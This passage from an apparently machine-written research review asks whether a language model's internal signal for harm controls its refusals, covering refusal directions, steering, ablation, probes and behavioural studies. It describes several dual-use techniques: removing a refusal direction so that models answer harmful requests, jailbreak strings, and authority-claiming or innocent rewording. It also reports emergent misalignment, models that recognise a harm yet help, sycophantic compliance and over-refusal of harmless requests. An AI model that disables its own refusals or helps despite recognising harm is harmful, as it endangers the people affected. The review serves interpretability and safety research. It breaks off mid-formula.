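# Does a Language Model's Recognition of Harm Control Whether It Refuses?

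## How harm recognition and refusal are defined and measured

Companies that offer language models as assistants train them to decline requests that could cause harm, such as requests for help with fraud. Refusing well seems to require recognizing that a request is harmful and then declining it. Researchers can look for each of these steps as a pattern in the numbers a model computes while processing text, and the two patterns do not always agree. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that learn to refuse harmful instructions also represent harmfulness as something distinct from refusal. If refusal depends on recognition, better recognition should lead to better refusals; otherwise, a model may have all the information it needs to refuse and still write the harmful text.

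Zhao and colleagues sorted their test instructions into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it learned to refuse, though models also answer some harmful requests that nobody has disguised.

Developers often accept more of one error to reduce the other. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the safety classifiers around Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline uses because the model's greater skill at cyber tasks called for a wider margin. These blocks come from a filter outside the model, so they are different from refusals that the model itself writes.

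### Scoring requests and replies

In these experiments, a request counts as harmful if a person or a classifier has labelled it harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used harmful instructions from four public test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Requests from such different sources are easy to tell apart, so a signal that separates them may partly reflect their wording.

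Arditi and colleagues searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counted any match as a refusal. Because this method does not measure whether a reply without such a phrase is harmful, or even coherent, they added a safety score, for which a second model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Gibberish would count as no refusal on the first score and might well pass as safe on the second.

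In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged replies by how much of the task they completed, whatever they announced, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to it and then don't do it. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Of the 3,200 replies, 17% completed the whole task, 4% completed a recognisable part of it and 77% completed none. In the other 2%, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with the human coders on 95 of 100 test replies.

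Their results also show that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A phrase list that relies on apologies would therefore miscount many recent refusals as compliance.

Researchers can also score recognition from the model's reply. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses a judge to check whether each reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds the help. A reply that does both is a "genuine refusal", and one that shows awareness but helps anyway is "informed compliance". A refusal that gives no sign of why the request is unsafe is a "blind refusal", and a reply that neither shows awareness nor refuses is "deflection". If the judge checked only for refusal, a damaged model that declines everything would look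 safe.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) divides the abilities further, into generating harmful text, refusing a request, explaining what makes it harmful, and detecting harm, and measures each separately. It again measures refusal by counting keywords, and it measures detection by accuracy on pairs of harmful and benign items.

All of these scores are based on text the model wrote. They do not measure what the model computed before writing it, and a model may detect a hazard without mentioning it in its reply.

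### Where to look inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes its reply one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back. The running total for each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write one layer's update like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

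$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attention, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, $\mathrm{MLP}$, transforms the vector at each token separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore add or subtract one component and let the rest of the computation continue. The value of the stream at a given layer and token is called an activation.

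A base model has been pretrained to predict large amounts of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Safety training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An assistant receives its input in a chat template, which places fixed markers around the user's request. One marker before the request opens the user's turn, and the markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's. Here, "template tokens" refers to the markers between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues call these post-instruction tokens and took their measurements there to see how the model formulates its response.

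Each token can attend to all earlier tokens, so activations at the last token of the request and the last template token can both draw on the whole request. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at these two positions. *HARC* (2026) keeps the same division, measuring harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens, and adds positions within the reply. A claim that a model "represents harm" is therefore incomplete without a specified layer and token.

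### Directions, scores and probes

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which one property varies. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. A researcher collects a set $D_1$ of prompts that have the property and a set $D_0$ of prompts that lack it, records the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at a fixed layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

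$$r = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x \in D_0} h(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, a vector of length one. The projection of a new activation onto it is a single number,

$$s(x) = \hat r^{\top} h(x),$$

which scores how far that activation lies along the direction. A harm score comes from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, and a refusal score from contrasting refused with answered ones.

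In a well-behaved assistant, the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions is nearly the same as the contrast between refused and answered ones. Arditi and colleagues computed what they named the refusal direction from average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Their models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and typically answered the harmless ones, so the averages alone could not show whether the direction represented harmfulness or refusal. They based the name on the effects of intervening on the direction.

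To illustrate the problem, suppose a model's residual stream holds only two numbers, and the model receives four requests. The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented request | Activation | Harm score | Refusal score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write a threatening letter to a neighbour | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | harmful, refused |
| B. Write an appeal for a charity that does not exist | (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | harmful, answered |
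| C. Explain how to kill a frozen computer process | (−4, 2) | −4 | 2 | harmless, refused |
| D. Suggest a recipe for bread | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | harmless, answered |

The harmful requests, A and B, average (3, 0.5), and the harmless ones average (−3, 0.5). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (6, 0), so the harm direction runs along the first number. Subtracting the average of the answered requests from that of the refused ones gives (0, 4), so the refusal direction runs along the second. With the cutoff at zero, the harm score classifies all four requests correctly as harmful or harmless. It predicts refusal correctly for A and D but not for B and C, which is no better than chance.

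Suppose the researcher had only A and D, the two cases in which the model behaves as its developer wants. The difference between them is (6, 4), which mixes both properties. C and D receive the same score along that direction, about −2.2, although the model refuses one and answers the other. The cases in which the model misbehaves let a researcher separate the two signals, which is why Zhao and colleagues collected them.

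A probe, like a projection, measures a property from an activation, but it is less constrained. It is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, that a researcher trains on labelled examples. A feature is a unit of internal activity with an interpretable meaning. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They don't have to choose the dictionary's properties beforehand, whereas a probe or a difference in means finds only the properties they labelled.

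"Recognises" and "believes" are shorthand for measured signals of these kinds, used without implying anything about awareness. Zhao and colleagues define a model's "belief" about a request by whether the model's activation falls in the cluster of harmful requests it refused or the cluster of harmless requests it accepted. "Refusal direction" is also shorthand. A reader of their forum post on the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a model answering "No" to a question has not refused anything. The researchers replied that the name is mainly a functional description, since steering along the direction makes the model produce words of refusal. They left open whether models encode the idea of declining to answer.

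### Three senses of "governs"

The claim that the harm signal governs refusal may mean that the signal predicts refusal, so that the model tends to refuse requests with high harm scores and answer those with low ones. Researchers can test this by comparing scores from a projection or a probe with a record of whether the model refused or answered. The claim fails in the invented example.

The claim may instead be about sufficiency, meaning that raising the harm signal on a harmless request is enough to make the model refuse. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction $\hat r$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs and checking whether it refuses. The steered activation is $\tilde h = h + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

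Or it may be about dependence, meaning that the model refuses because of the harm signal, so that lowering the signal removes the refusal. The tool for this is ablation, which takes a component out of the activations during the run. (Subtracting a multiple of the direction also lowers the signal, without removing it altogether.)

One of these claims can be true while the other is false, because a signal can be enough to cause refusal without being the only thing that does. If adding to the first number of request D produced a refusal, the harm signal would be sufficient in that case. But the invented model also refuses request C, which has a harm score of −4, so something else, perhaps the word "kill", must also be able to trigger a refusal. The model might therefore still refuse A if the harm signal were removed.

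Steering the harm signal by adding $\alpha \hat r_{\text{harm}}$ to an activation also changes its refusal score at that layer by $\alpha\, \hat r_{\text{refusal}}^{\top} \hat r_{\text{harm}}$, which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. If they overlap, steering raises the refusal score directly, so the resulting refusals are weak evidence about whether later layers turn the harm signal into refusal.

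Neither ablation nor steering is conclusive. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, ablation suggests necessity on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context. Both can push activations into states that no ordinary input produces. Steering may also bypass the computation that would normally create the signal, in which case it demonstrates a possible route to refusal but not the usual one. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after ablation does not establish that a model ignores the removed information, since a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. They add that a direction that steers refusal successfully need not be the only structure that represents it.

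### Why accurate decoding does not show use

Probes take little compute and are often very accurate. But Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is separate from the model, so its accuracy shows what an activation contains, not whether the model uses it. An activation may carry information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. A very flexible probe can even find patterns in noise, and a standard check for this is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. This check does not address the first two problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

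Probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations of tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those activations between images no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping changed the answers even though probes recovered little about the count. By analogy, a model could have a harm signal that affects its behavior even if a probe fails to find it.

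In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can detect in a language model and what affects the model's answers, using truth instead of harm as the property. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe that detects truth from the model's activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how heavily the probe weighs them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. They then ablated groups of features of equal size. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on group size. Removing features that only the probe weighed heavily flipped about 6%, although it changed the probe's output the most. Removing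 random features flipped 1%.

The gap was considerably smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, with figures of 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The figure for shared features remained higher across five resamplings of the data. These results come from one model and one probe. The ablation also biased the answers toward "false" rather than making them more honest. In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". Still, a probe can detect truth well even when much of the information it uses has little influence on the answer, and there is no obvious reason why a harm probe would differ.

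A signal inside a model can be useful for detection whether or not the model itself uses it. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, a difference-in-means direction computed from unrelated prompts separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99% on a standard measure of detection.

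## What models say about harm compared with what they do

Models usually classify harmful requests accurately when asked directly. One behavioural test of whether recognition controls refusal is therefore to ask a model to describe a harm and, in a separate prompt, to help cause it. Bugaud (2026) ran this test in *Unpredictable Safety* on five open-weight models: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1.

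Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven domains and gave every scenario to the models in two forms. The analytical prompt gave the model a role such as auditor and asked it to identify the harm, analyse the violations and recommend protections. The operational prompt asked for help in committing the harm and avoiding detection. Each model answered each prompt three times, which produced 4,200 responses in total. Gemma 3, one of the models under test, then scored the responses from 1 to 5 for how well they identified the harm and how much harmful guidance they gave.

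The relevant measure counts model-scenario pairs in which the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in the analytical form and at least 3 for harmful guidance in the operational form. Each domain has 100 pairs in total.

| Domain | Harmful guidance given (% of operational responses) | Harm identified, guidance still given (% of pairs) | 95% interval for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7 | 4 | 1 to 8 |
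| Corruption | 21.7 | 13 | 7 to 20 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 14 | 8 to 21 |
| Election manipulation | 25.0 | 14 | 8 to 21 |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7 | 39 | 29 to 49 |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7 | 53 | 43 to 63 |
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 79 | 71 to 87 |

In surveillance, a model that could explain what was wrong with a scheme usually helped design it anyway. But a pair qualifies only if the model helped, and the domains with the most help also have the most qualifying pairs. Much of the spread from 4% to 79% may therefore reflect how readily the models help in each domain, rather than how well they recognise the harm. The 4% for trafficking is also a share of all pairs, so it is not directly the rate of help among models that had identified trafficking.

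The models differed a good deal. Llama 3.3 gave harmful guidance in none of its 60 operational responses on environmental crime but in 52% of those on surveillance. Mistral Nemo gave it in 27% of its responses on trafficking and in every response on surveillance.

Bugaud repeated the scenarios with five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. These models helped much less often, with average rates of harmful guidance from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. The rates were again highest for scientific fraud and surveillance. Copilot adds its own instructions and may add filters, so the figures are for the product as a whole. Bugaud reports that the gap between knowledge and action reappears in these models, citing averages of 9.1% in the analytical form and 4.7% in the operational form. But both figures measure how often the models complied,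 not how often they identified harm. On Bugaud's reading, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the harms and consistently refused to help, as one would expect if recognition controlled refusal.

### Refusing without understanding

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing without showing that they understood the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* separates these blind refusals from genuine ones, and its judge scores recognition and refusal in two independent calls. For some requests, the judge receives a human-written description of the hazard. For openly harmful requests, it must identify the hazard itself, so the score also depends on what the judge recognizes.

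In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) give rates for a similar set of four outcomes, but they test understanding with separate questions. They study assistants like those built into smart glasses. They gave nine models 2,902 harmful requests, each a short first-person video with a spoken query. They then asked each model what the user intended to do and whether the action could cause harm, to whom, how and with what result. A request counted as understood if the model named the intended action correctly and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its answer about the harm. Any reply that withheld the harmful help counted as a refusal, including a warning with a safer suggestion.

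| Model | Understood, refused (%) | Understood, answered (%) | Not understood, refused (%) | Not understood, answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 43.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
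| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 62.6 |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 53.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 |

Together, the nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. Understanding predicts refusal, but less strongly than these pooled figures imply, because Muse Spark both understands the most requests and refuses the most. The average difference within a model is about 16 percentage points, and for Baichuan 1.5 it is about 2 points.

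One request was about secretly recording another person. Baichuan refused it but judged it harmless when questioned separately. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the intent, the person affected and the loss of privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera.

The refusals without understanding are hard to interpret. VITA-1.5 named the intended action for only a third of the requests, so it may have refused many requests it had misheard. Muse Spark refused about 65% of the requests it failed to understand by this standard, but it may have recognized that a request was dangerous without identifying the victim or the mechanism. Every request in the benchmark is harmful, so the results cannot show whether these models would refuse harmless requests as often.

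A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that had been labeled non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these answers, 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among the larger and closed models, the share of genuine refusals was 70.4% to 90.9%, depending on the language. A score that counts every harmless answer as a refusal would therefore credit the weaker models with caution when they had failed at the task.

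### Self-assessment by harmfully fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. When those examples are narrowly harmful, such as code with security holes, a model may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Several groups have asked such models to describe themselves.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they collected ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept the one GPT-4.1 scored as most harmful. They also asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. In the least direct, the model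 answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmful" or "harmless".

On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models' measured harmfulness averaged 0.07. The models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 and rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.39 and rated themselves at 0.36. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

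Self-ratings matched measured harmfulness less closely after the corrective training. The trivia models' self-ratings fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The full-size model had nearly recovered, with a measured harmfulness of 0.18, so most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings had improved much more than their behaviour.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice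 and bad legal advice always chose the aligned description, yet they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively, counting the worst of ten replies. A smaller set of tests on Llama 3.1 70B produced the same grouping, slightly less cleanly.

The worst-of-ten measure may exaggerate the contradiction, because it counts a model as harmful on a question if even one of ten answers is harmful, even when "aligned" fairly describes its usual reply. The forced choice is also crude. The three models that always chose the aligned description scored 0.28 to 0.41 on a separate self-assessment, which averaged four question formats on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The original model scored 0.04, so the fine-tuning had partly changed the three models' self-reports.

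A second test used specific replies instead of general labels. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own earlier reply beside an invented reply of opposite harmfulness, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own reply in 99% of cases where that reply was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code did so in 14% of such cases, but in 97% of cases where its own reply was harmless. Both models seem to choose whichever reply fits their description of themselves, which would not require any memory of what they wrote.

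These models may have little self-knowledge on which to base their self-reports. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked harmfully fine-tuned models "Who are you?" a hundred times each. Most gave inconsistent answers and often failed to name their true developer. All but one of the fine-tuned models also did little better than chance at distinguishing their own summaries of news articles from another model's.

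A model that calls itself misaligned is making a claim about itself, not about a particular request. Weckauff and colleagues came closer to testing harm recognition by asking the models to predict how a judge would score the harmfulness of replies they had just been shown. All six fine-tuned models overestimated the harmfulness scores of their harmless replies and underestimated those of their harmful ones. The fine-tuning may have distorted their sense of harm, but any inaccurate rater whose guesses cluster around the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

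### What the gap can and cannot establish

Bugaud's two prompts differ in wording as well as task. The analytical prompt presupposes a harm and leaves the model to describe it, while many operational prompts make the request look like ordinary work. By Bugaud's count, 81% of the operational prompts included a claim to a role or authority, such as that of a city official, and 47% used engineering vocabulary. These two kinds of wording appeared together most often in surveillance and scientific fraud. In the domains where models helped least, the prompts mostly named the harm in plain criminal terms. The trafficking and surveillance prompts therefore differ in wording as well as subject, and Bugaud has not yet tested the two separately.

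The wording of a query can strongly affect whether a model refuses, even when the harmful material stays the same. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave six video models the same harmful videos with either openly harmful or innocent-sounding text queries. The models refused 53.05% of the openly harmful queries and gave harmful answers to 35.84%. With innocent-sounding queries, refusals fell to 14.22% and harmful answers rose to 48.33%. The models labelled the videos' content with an average accuracy of 91%, so they could see what was in them, though this doesn't show that they judged it harmful. Adding an instruction to base the decision on harmful material in the video cut harmful answers to 0.80%. The models could evidently act on what they saw when the prompt told them to, but often didn't do so otherwise.

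The scores come mostly from other models. No person checked the ratings in the seven-domain study. A second judge, Llama 3.3, rescored 140 responses and agreed closely with Gemma 3 on which ones gave harmful guidance (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That supports the guidance ratings but not the harm-identification ratings, and the two judges may make the same mistakes. Han and colleagues used three human raters for each of 225 answers, and their judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.894 against the majority vote. They chose the cutoff of 3 because it gave the best agreement on those same answers, so the figure is probably a little too high.

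Some of these requests may also not have warranted refusal. In the surveillance domain, the models gave guidance in 93.3% of responses about monitoring employees and 73.3% of those about monitoring dissent. In the labour domain, guidance ranged from 0% for exploiting migrants to 84.4% for monitoring workers. A person could think that workplace monitoring harms employees and still regard designing such a system as a legitimate job. Similarly, a model's harm signal might control refusal only above a level of severity that trafficking reaches and workplace monitoring does not, which would be compatible with the seven-domain results. Harm to the user raises a similar difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4% of requests that endangered another person in view, but only 46.8% of those that endangered the user. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat risks to the user as a personal choice.

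Another common explanation is that models know a request is harmful but comply to please the user. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested part of this idea by fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on flattering replies, with and without an intervention that limits how much flattery a model learns. In the largest model, the intervention reduced flattery by 53.5 percentage points but raised refusal of direct harmful requests by only 1.7. In the smallest, it reduced flattery by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1. The intervention helped more when the user added emotional pressure to comply, and a selected version of the largest model then refused 26.4 points more often. Eagerness to please may therefore explain some compliance under pressure, but it does not seem to explain most compliance with plain requests. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models recognised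 the harm, and they treat "knows but answers anyway" as a hypothesis that needs such a measure.

When a model correctly describes a harm and then helps with it, ignorance of the harm does not plausibly explain the help. The operational request may have produced no harm signal, or one too weak or too poorly connected to cause a refusal. Replies that warn of a hazard and then help, and written reasoning that notes the harm before the model complies, are stronger evidence that a signal was present but failed to cause a refusal, because the recognition and the help come from the same prompt. Even then, a written warning may not reflect the computation that led the model to help. Distinguishing a missing signal from an ineffective one requires measuring the harm signal while the model processes the operational request.

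## Separate internal directions for harm and for refusal

To test whether a model recognizes the harm in a request it answers, researchers need a direction that tracks harm independently of refusal. Much of the later work builds on a direction that Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024. They named it after refusal, but many readers thought it represented harmfulness.

### One direction that controls refusal

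Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and every template token after the request. These differences were candidate directions. Using a separate set of prompts, they chose one direction per model based on how well it caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed, with little other change in behaviour.

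To test whether the direction was sufficient for refusal, they added it to the activations at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models refused requests they normally answered. To test whether refusal depended on the direction, they ablated it throughout the model during 100 harmful instructions. The models refused fewer of these and wrote more unsafe replies. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed little in most models, so a general loss of ability does not explain the drop in refusals. Scores on a test of truthfulness did fall, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics models refuse.

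It is easy to see why readers took this for a harmfulness direction. If $\mu$ is the average activation on harmful instructions and $\nu$ is the average on harmless ones, the direction is $r = \mu - \nu$. Adding it to the average harmless activation gives

$$\nu + r = \nu + (\mu - \nu) = \mu,$$

which is the average harmful activation. A model that refuses after this addition may do so because its later layers now process the request as a harmful one. But $\mu$ also contains whatever a model computes in order to refuse those instructions, and the addition may trigger that directly.

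The steered replies do not show whether the added direction represents harm or refusal. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with the direction added refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous and potentially harmful. This looks like a changed judgement about harm, but a model that has learned to give reasons when it refuses might also produce a reason to fit a refusal it has already begun. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

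Researchers still name these directions inconsistently. Two papers from June 2026 compute a direction in the same way, by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, and both cite Arditi and colleagues for the method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* calls the result a refusal direction, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* calls it a harmfulness direction.

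Whether the direction is said to represent harm or refusal affects how an experiment is interpreted. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak, a string of characters that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. On 128 requests that the model normally refused, activations at the last token lay far along the direction. They stayed there when a random string of the same length was added, but the jailbreak string moved them to about where harmless requests lie. If the direction represents harm, the jailbreak made the model represent the requests as harmless. If it represents refusal, the model may still have represented the harm. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such strings barely changed activations along a harm direction, which favours the second interpretation, but the 2024 result comes from only one model and one string.

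Removing one direction suppresses refusal more fully in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing a single direction never eliminated more than 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent.

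Reblitz-Richardson also gave three of these models 48 moral scenarios to judge, before and after removing the refusal direction. If that direction also carried the model's moral judgement, removing it should make the answers worse. In OLMo and Qwen, removing it changed accuracy no more than removing random directions did. In Llama, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgement therefore look separable in OLMo and Qwen but entangled in Llama. This is only indirect evidence about the harm signal, because judging a moral scenario is a different task from recognising a harmful request.

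### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. A direction that represents refusal should therefore have something in common across harmful and harmless requests, while a direction that represents harm should not appear in all of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern requests beyond the model's abilities, two concern requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and one is over-refusal of harmless requests.

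For each kind of refusal, they took 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones, and computed the difference between their mean activations at a template token near the start of the reply. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, the similarity between kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and it was close to zero for several pairs. Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests.

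A similarity of 0.5 still leaves a lot in common. Suppose that each direction, scaled to length one, is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part $u_i$ of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Then

$$\hat r_i^{\top}\hat r_j = (c + u_i)^{\top}(c + u_j) = \lVert c\rVert^2,$$

so a similarity of 0.5 would mean that the shared part accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Strong steering along any one of them would also push the activation a good way along the others. The pairs near zero show that this picture is too simple for all eleven, but it helps explain what happened when Joad and colleagues steered with them.

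The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and without steering each model refused exactly half of each type. In Gemma, steering along any of the eleven directions raised refusals to 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Steering made the models refuse more often, but it didn't make them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

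When steering is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, the effects of different directions can differ only slightly. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. The directions for vague or impossible requests took effect somewhat more gradually than the safety directions, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together.

The directions differed more in the style of refusal. A model was asked how to steal money from an old woman. Steering it along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it reply that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it could not understand the question, and one of the safety directions made it answer that stealing is illegal and immoral. A language model classified the replies by style. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person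 produced refusals about capability in every case. The link between direction and style is looser in Llama, where the same direction most often produced refusals about safety (48%).

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. They found a small core of features that recurred across the eleven kinds and many others that appeared in only one or a few. Steering along the average of ten refusal-related features also made the models refuse more, while steering along random features had much weaker effects. A language model that labelled the features described several of the shared ones as responding to harmful content in one benchmark and to the limits of the model's abilities in another. A feature active in both settings is more plausibly related to declining than to harm.

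Joad and colleagues chose their features by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so their method cannot separate harm from refusal within the safety categories. The evidence that the shared part represents refusal comes from the categories that don't involve harm.

The removal tests also suggest a shared component. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds, and removing it reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of warranted refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a single kind mostly reversed far fewer. Their two findings about the general safety direction are hard to reconcile. They write that removing it made refusals collapse on the safety prompts, but they report that it reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on the pooled test set.

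### Harm and refusal at different tokens

All of these directions come from tokens near the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues (July 2025) suspected that harmfulness might be easier to find at earlier tokens. They had noticed that models refused significantly fewer of the same harmful instructions when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggests that refusal forms partly at those tokens.

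They therefore compared the last instruction token with the last template token, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by the last instruction token, so any later change comes from computation at the template tokens.

Zhao and colleagues used plainly worded instructions, without jailbreaks, for all four of their groups. They averaged the activations of the harmful instructions that the model refused, and did the same for the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked which average the other two groups lay closer to. One version of their measure is a difference between cosine similarities,

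$$s(x) = \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}\big) - \cos\big(h(x), \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}\big),$$

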